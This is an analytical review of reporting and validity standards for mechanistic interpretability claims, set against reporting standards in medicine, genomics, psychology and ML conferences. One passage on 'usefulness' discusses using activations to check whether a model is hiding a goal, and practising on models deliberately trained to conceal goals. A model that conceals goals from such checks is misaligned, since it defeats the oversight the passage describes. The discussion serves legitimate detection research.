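| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| A test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| A score used in place of an assumption | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu disclose this, but they still present the absence of assumption sections in all 30 papers as their most robust finding. An abstract doesn't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the coders would probably have found none even if half the papers had one. The audit can show what readers learn from abstracts, but not what the full texts omit.

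The count for the last row depends on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Under a strict rule, 19 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption, and under a permissive rule, 26 did. When another coder went through the records, agreement with the strict codes was close to chance for disclosure (κ = 0.08) and low for the use of scores (κ = 0.25).

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a form readers can recognise. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that the abstracts contained too little information to judge. But the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because an ablation effect doesn't identify a mechanism without further assumptions.

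### Grading a claim

Mechanistic Validity also sorts claims into tiers. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* describes five, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

| Tier | Main evidence required | An example from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and one measurement | Features of sparse autoencoders |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating random components does | The IOI circuit |
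| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can reproduce the behaviour, ablating it affects other tasks much less, and the result holds across templates, ablation methods or seeds (at least two of the three) | Copy suppression |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size | Induction heads |
| Validated | Every component's function is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and researchers have tested where the mechanism stops working | Modular addition in a tiny transformer |

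The weakest kind of evidence for a claim determines its tier, so a circuit with excellent ablation results stays in the lowest tier if its measurements are unreliable. Two verdicts are separate from the tiers: "disconfirmed", and "underdetermined" for cases where several explanations fit equally well. "Underdetermined" would have suited the dispute over matrices and cosets.

This is more informative than a single score, because each verdict has to include the weakest evidence and the experiment that would raise the tier. But the site applies its tiers inconsistently. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order above. According to that page, no published interpretability paper has reached the top tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists two claims there. Copy suppression and the Greater-Than circuit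 are each a tier lower on one page than on the other. The audit page recognises five kinds of claim, while Mechanistic Validity's taxonomy, last updated in May 2026, has seven. Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* also gives a second audit procedure, with four steps. Two auditors who start from different pages could therefore follow the rules and still grade the same paper differently.

The site's own sample verdict doesn't seem to meet its standard either. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* gives the grade "mechanistically supported" to the claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small mediates subject-verb agreement. That page requires at least two variants of ablation for this grade, but the scope statement for the same layer lists only zero ablation. It also lists specificity, another requirement for the grade, as untested.

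The layer scores 0.48 for how often patching produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Report a Baseline* requires comparing this score with those for random vectors and an untrained model, and says that 0.48 would not be a finding if random vectors scored 0.44. It marks both comparisons as not yet computed for this layer. The claim would be "causally suggestive" at most under the site's rules.

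Some of the site's figures match the papers it cites. It lists a logit difference of 3.10 for the IOI circuit and 3.56 for the full model, as Wang and colleagues do. For the Greater-Than circuit, it reports scores of 72.7% and 81.7% and a recovery of 89.5%, although 72.7 divided by 81.7 is 89.0%.

Several pages cite Miller and colleagues for a more important figure, that the IOI circuit's faithfulness falls below 50% under other ablation methods, and *Verdicts* names resampling as the cause. This figure is harder to trace because Miller and colleagues report in their main text that resampling gives lower scores but don't give the figure there. The site also leaves out that ablating connections moved the median well above 100%, so a reader would think the 87% could only be too high.

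The site's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit confuses what the circuit recovers with what ablating it removes. It also says that whether Pythia models use the same structure is unknown, but Tigges and colleagues had published results on this in 2024. It says that the IOI paper relied only on ablation and never steered the circuit towards a particular name, although Wang and colleagues came very close to that with their role-swapping patch. The site's main pages don't list an author, so it isn't clear who would correct these mistakes. The site's lists of questions are useful to an auditor, but anyone relying on one of its grades should check it against the original paper.

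### Who would do the checking

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML to add their five parts to the submission checklist. Reviewers would check them once, before publication. But researchers found many of the problems with the IOI circuit later, and didn't always report them in papers. Lan and colleagues mention a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone who read only the paper wouldn't see them.

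Their proposed platform would collect such results, including failed replications and experiments too small for a paper. Users could also link a claim to the plots and earlier claims it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, everyone following the claim would get a warning. If ACDC's answer key had had such links, its users could have learned at once that it assumed zero ablation.

The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues hope that reviewing will become a visible part of a researcher's record, as contributing code is on GitHub, but they haven't tested whether this would attract enough people. Their main example, the conflict between the matrix and coset accounts, gives the proposal little support because those teams already used the same setup.

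They describe an imaginary audit to show what one could catch. A study claims to have found the components that make a model label a patient's symptoms as urgent. The auditors reproduce its plots and find nothing wrong with the prompts or the patching. Then they notice that the study scored only the probability of "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 40% to 50% and the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 25%. "Urgent" is still twice as likely as "non-urgent", so the logit difference hasn't changed and the patch hasn't affected the choice between them. The auditors find that several supposedly important components have little or no effect on this difference, so they reject the study's central claim.

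An audit like that takes experts and time, so Lan and colleagues also tried using a language model instead. They gave it a written explanation of a circuit and a list of criteria, such as evidence that the circuit is sufficient and results on held-out data. They told it to mark a criterion as unmet if the text offered no clear evidence for it. In the one trial they report, the model judged that a toy write-up of an IOI circuit met eight of ten criteria. The two unmet criteria were repeating the analysis with other random seeds and trying other ways to break ties.

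One trial shows that the tool runs. Testing whether its verdicts are right would require comparing them with those of human auditors, or planting errors in a write-up and counting how many it finds. None of the ten criteria requires a paper to report the replacement value, and a tool that only reads the text will accept a false number if the sentence around it is clear.

Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could rerun the code from papers while people check the output. MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator from February 2026, already reruns code from interpretability studies, and this exposed problems that did not show in the written reports.

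### Deciding in advance what would count

Even a complete report can describe a test that the authors chose because it came out well. Bugaud's procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate, is meant to prevent this. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and tests it blind on held-out models. The researcher must record the criterion for success before the test data exist. Next, the researcher intervenes at several strengths and with controls, for instance by editing weights or holding activations at chosen values. The researcher reports the size of the effect and any alternative explanations for it. Finally, the researcher tests the claim on inputs unlike the original ones.

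Bugaud's results come from small recurrent networks, which are easy to train in large numbers. Held-out models are much harder to obtain for large language models, since a developer may train only one of each kind. A blind test also can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same prediction. For example, the matrix and coset accounts would both have correctly predicted how the network ranks its answers.

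When researchers fix their criteria in advance, readers don't have to wonder whether they picked the thresholds after seeing the results. In a study of the IOI circuit, Mahale decided beforehand to treat the disagreement between analyses as serious only if the confidence interval for its rate lay entirely above 20%. The interval's lower bound was 72.5%. Mahale also decided that a finding would be fit to file with a regulator only if at least 80% of the analyses agreed on it under the loosest of three requirements. The most common finding reached 41%.

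The same study shows a limit of disclosure rules. One team could get the most common finding (early layers) and another the next most common (late layers, at 28%). Both could report every setting they used and meet every requirement in the table of proposals, and their findings would still contradict each other. Readers of either report would see the problem only if the team had also run the analysis with other defensible settings. Of the standards discussed here, the upper tiers of Mechanistic Validity come closest to requiring that.

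*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims that a model draws on a particular internal variable when it explains its own behaviour. For each type of evidence, it names another explanation that would produce the same result and a control that can distinguish the two. It tested three methods of increasing strength, and all three gave apparently positive results but failed their controls. Reporting only the inputs, interventions and metrics, without the controls, would have made all three methods look successful.

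### Should usefulness be the standard instead?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this kind of proof. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for working directly on problems that matter for AI safety and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them. On this view, a team that builds a monitor for cyberattacks should count how many attacks the monitor catches. If it catches enough, the team doesn't need to list the assumptions under which the monitor's directions represent malicious intent.

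Lin and Liu largely accept this. Their norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so a team that reports its monitor's detection rate and makes no claims about mechanisms is exempt. ROME's success at editing facts supports the distinction, which *Case Studies* sums up as "A tool can work for the wrong reasons." Someone who only wants to change a fact can use ROME without believing anything about where the model stored it.

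Lan and colleagues reply that "it works" also needs a definition. If a team says that a vector steers well, readers need to know on which benchmark, and whether that benchmark resembles the setting where people will use the vector. If deployment shows that it doesn't, the team has to test on other benchmarks. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found probes that performed poorly on long inputs. The validity statement for a claim about usefulness can therefore be shorter, leaving out completeness and rival mechanisms, but it still has to give the inputs and the metric.

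Usefulness is hardest to measure when a wrong answer may stay hidden. A missed cyberattack will often come to light, but if a team reads a model's activations and concludes that the model isn't hiding a goal, the team may not find out for a long time whether it was right. The team can practise on models that researchers have trained to hide a goal, but then its confidence depends on assuming that a naturally misaligned model would look similar inside. That assumption belongs in the report for the same reason as Lin and Liu's.

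A finding can also be useful before anyone has established it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) considers models trained on scientific data, where researchers may mistake the mechanism inside the model for the mechanism in nature. It recommends treating such findings as hypotheses for specialists to test in their own field. Under this advice, authors can publish early as long as they say that the finding is a hypothesis.

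Other objections are that the field is too young for standards and that its techniques change too fast. Lan and colleagues answer that patching, steering and circuit discovery are likely to last, and that early drafts of a standard will at least show where researchers disagree. *high level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, whose author is known as a sceptic of the field, also favours more rigour. It describes much of the early work as "just-so stories" but notes a definite improvement.

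Lin and Liu take more seriously the worry that authors will paste the same paragraph of assumptions into every paper. They want reviewers to look for assumptions specific to the experiment and results that could refute them. For example, "We assume that the circuit is complete" would fit any circuit paper, so it is less useful to a reviewer than "We assume that no head outside these 26 affects the choice of name, and ablating the other 118 together would show otherwise."

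## What reporting standards have achieved in other sciences

Other sciences have had written reporting standards for up to thirty years, long enough to see whether authors follow them or paste in a stock paragraph. Researchers have often measured whether a standard changed what authors report, but seldom whether the better reports made findings safer to reuse.

### What CONSORT changed in reports of clinical trials

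The best evidence comes from medicine. In 1996, a group of trialists, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist and flow diagram for trials that assign patients to treatments at random. The 2001 version has 22 items, including how researchers chose the number of patients, generated the random sequence, and hid each upcoming assignment from the staff enrolling patients. A doctor who knew the next assignment might steer sicker patients away from the new drug.

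Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, although only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. The table shows the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported an item adequately, divided by the share in other journals.

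| Item | Ratio | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How staff were kept from foreseeing assignments | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56–1.62 |

A ratio of 1.81 means that if 30% of trials in other journals reported the item adequately, 54% of trials in endorsing journals did. The large gains are all for technical details that authors could easily leave out. CONSORT made no difference to the description of the treatments, perhaps because trial reports already included one.

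None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so stricter editors, rather than endorsement, may explain any better reporting in endorsing journals. Three of the five reviewers had led the development of CONSORT. Endorsement can mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out whether editors checked that authors had followed it.

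### What endorsing journals let through

Under two CONSORT items, authors should report every outcome they planned to measure, and declare and explain any changes. If a trial measures 20 outcomes for a treatment that does nothing, on average one will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Authors who choose their outcomes after seeing the results can report only that one.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. The researchers compared each article with the trial's earlier protocol or, if there was none, its entry in a public registry. They accepted any change the authors had declared. Even so, 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction, and the researchers wrote to the journal about each of these trials.

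| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. Both positions conflict with the standard the journals had endorsed.

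This is consistent with the earlier review because the two studies measured different things. A reader can tell from the article alone whether it explains the random sequence, but needs a dated record from before the trial to notice that an outcome has changed. Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, and Goldacre and colleagues know of two mistakes of their own among the 756 discrepancies they reported. So outsiders can do such checks reliably, but the journals had not done them, and they never published 35 of the 58 letters.

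### Gene expression data that nobody could find

Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers who follow MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), a standard proposed in 2001, report the raw data, the processed data, descriptions of the samples, the experimental design and the array, and the laboratory and data-processing methods. Brazma (2009) writes in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that most scientific journals came to require it. *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* recounts that the *Nature* journals began requiring it in 2002 and made authors deposit their data in a public repository. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent for interpretability guidelines.

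In *Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) tested whether other scientists could use what authors had provided. Two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two results in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable, although the journal belonged to the group that had required authors to deposit their data. Where the numbers differed, it was usually because the data were incompletely labelled or their processing was incompletely described.

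This comes closer to measuring safe reuse than anything in the CONSORT studies. But it has no comparison group from before MIAME, so it can't show whether the standard helped. It shows only that the standard had not ensured that others could repeat the analyses.

Later compliance also looks poor. *MicroRNA biomarkers of type 2 diabetes*, a review that graded studies mainly by MIAME, found that 85% of the studies did not report raw array data and only 23% described the experimental design well enough for others to repeat it. The review also applied guidelines for other laboratory methods, so some of these studies may not have used arrays.

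### Constraints on generality

The closest precedent for a validity statement comes from psychology. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement to "identify and justify target populations for the reported findings". By populations they mean situations and stimuli as well as people. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* explains that, under this proposal, authors list the features of participants, materials, procedures and context that they think the effect depends on, the features that they think make no difference, and possible influences that they did not vary.

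The list of features thought to make no difference is useful because others can test it. For the IOI circuit, that list might well have included the object being given, which Zhang and colleagues later found can change the circuit's answer.

How readers should treat an unlisted condition is less clear. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry from the open-science training project FORRT, says readers may assume that it doesn't matter. This pushes authors to be thorough, but an interpretability researcher who had never thought about replacement values would then be claiming that they make no difference. It seems safer to treat an unlisted condition as untested.

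A statement of conditions written in advance also settles which later studies count as direct replications, as *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues. Without one, authors can explain away any failed replication. A blog post, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, remarks that authors sometimes seem to remember the conditions only after someone fails to replicate their study.

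The idea has spread somewhat. SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017) brought it to ecologists within months, and SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* gives social psychologists recommendations and model statements. Psychology therefore offers a format for validity statements, but there seems to be no published test of whether its own statements change what readers conclude or how often replications succeed.

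### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory. It also began to expect, but not require, code from accepted papers that present new algorithms. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of final papers with code rose to 74%, from under 50% the year before. The checklist and the code policy started together, so their effects on this rise can't be separated. Reviewers could confirm the code for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported providing it, and 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues, who include organisers of the conference, say they have no conclusive evidence that papers improved.

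Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied checklists from 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences. According to their authors' answers, the submissions reported eight of ten items more often than 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. But people had checked the 2018 papers by hand, so the study may have overestimated the gain. The answers hardly changed over the following year. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to every item fell below this trend, probably because some authors had ticked every box without checking.

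Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the forms to make authors more accountable, and the EMNLP conference did so in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the published forms. When main-track authors answered "no" and were required to explain, 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Length is a crude measure, since "we used only public data" can be a good answer. Contradictory answers are better evidence of box-ticking. In 15.5% of main-track forms, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it, for instance saying they had used no datasets or tools and then saying they had documented them.

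According to the rules reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), NeurIPS now rejects papers that lack the checklist, asks reviewers to consider it, and publishes it with the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because authors fill it in themselves.

Using a language model to read the answers doesn't solve this. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes such an assistant at NeurIPS. When experimenters rewrote the checklist explanations without changing the papers, the assistant's ratings improved.

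### Code that somebody runs

A link to code is easier to check than a ticked box, but people still have to check it. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, used a language model and automatic downloads to look for code from papers at five conferences. At NeurIPS 2021, 1,544 papers had a link that seemed to lead to code. The researchers could download 1,121 of these repositories, and 897 had training or test code, which is 38% of all papers at the conference that year.

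That share rose to 51% in 2024 and stayed at around half in 2025, at 49%. In the counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues, the share fell sharply in 2025 only at ICCV, from 48% to 41%, and rose slightly at ICML, although they report a marked decline at all five conferences.

Published results often can't be reproduced even when the code is available. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers that had open code and data. The attempt succeeded for only a quarter of them.

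AI agents have made it much easier to try to reproduce published results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes how 1,221 people used coding agents in 2026 to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at the conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Many of the other papers may still be right, because materials were missing and some tests ran at a reduced scale. The agents also make mistakes. The organisers withdrew one accusation after finding that the agent had compared running times in different units.

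Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) mention that correction in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, which describes the most complete scheme so far. At the STAI-X conference, authors filled in one row for each table or figure, giving the command that produces it, the expected output, the tolerance, and whether others could reproduce all, part or none of it. An AI agent then ran the code where it could, and people decided which problems to raise. Unresolved problems kept a paper out of the proceedings.

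Of 133 results, 85 did not pass the agent's check. Nobody asked the authors for anything on 68 of these, since a run can fail because data are private or the full experiment takes too long. Three results that did pass still needed clarification or repair. Reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. They closed all 20 after the authors responded, although some results remained only partly verified.

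This scheme combines the features that seem to matter elsewhere. Its fields are specific, like the CONSORT items with the largest gains. Someone other than the author checks the entries, whereas the medical journals and EMNLP apparently had no such check. The checker also has the code, whereas most failures in the *Nature Genetics* study came from missing data. No experiment has separated the effects of these features, and Dong and colleagues had no comparison group of unaudited papers. Authors can also influence the audit, because the agent's requests depend partly on the limitations they declare.

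### Rerunning a network

Sharing code and exact prompts should achieve more in interpretability than in medicine. If a clinical trial report leaves out how the staff assigned treatments, researchers can't repeat the trial on the same patients, and a new trial with new patients won't supply the missing detail. With open weights, a second interpretability team can load the same network, run the same prompts and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If the paper omits the replacement value but the code is shared, the team can look it up. A conference could therefore check a circuit's score much as STAI-X checked its tables.

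Registration, however, works less well for interpretability. Researchers register a trial before the patients' results exist, but a released model is available the whole time. A team could try thousands of analyses, as Mahale did openly, and then register the one that worked. A registration date is convincing only if the test uses something the team could not have examined beforehand, such as the held-out models in Bugaud's procedure.

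An exact rerun confirms only the reported number. A second team learns more by repeating the test with its own prompts, but to do that it needs to know which of the original choices were deliberate, and this may not be clear from the code alone.

When a model is closed, outside readers depend on what the developer wrote down, just as readers of a clinical trial depend on the trial's report.
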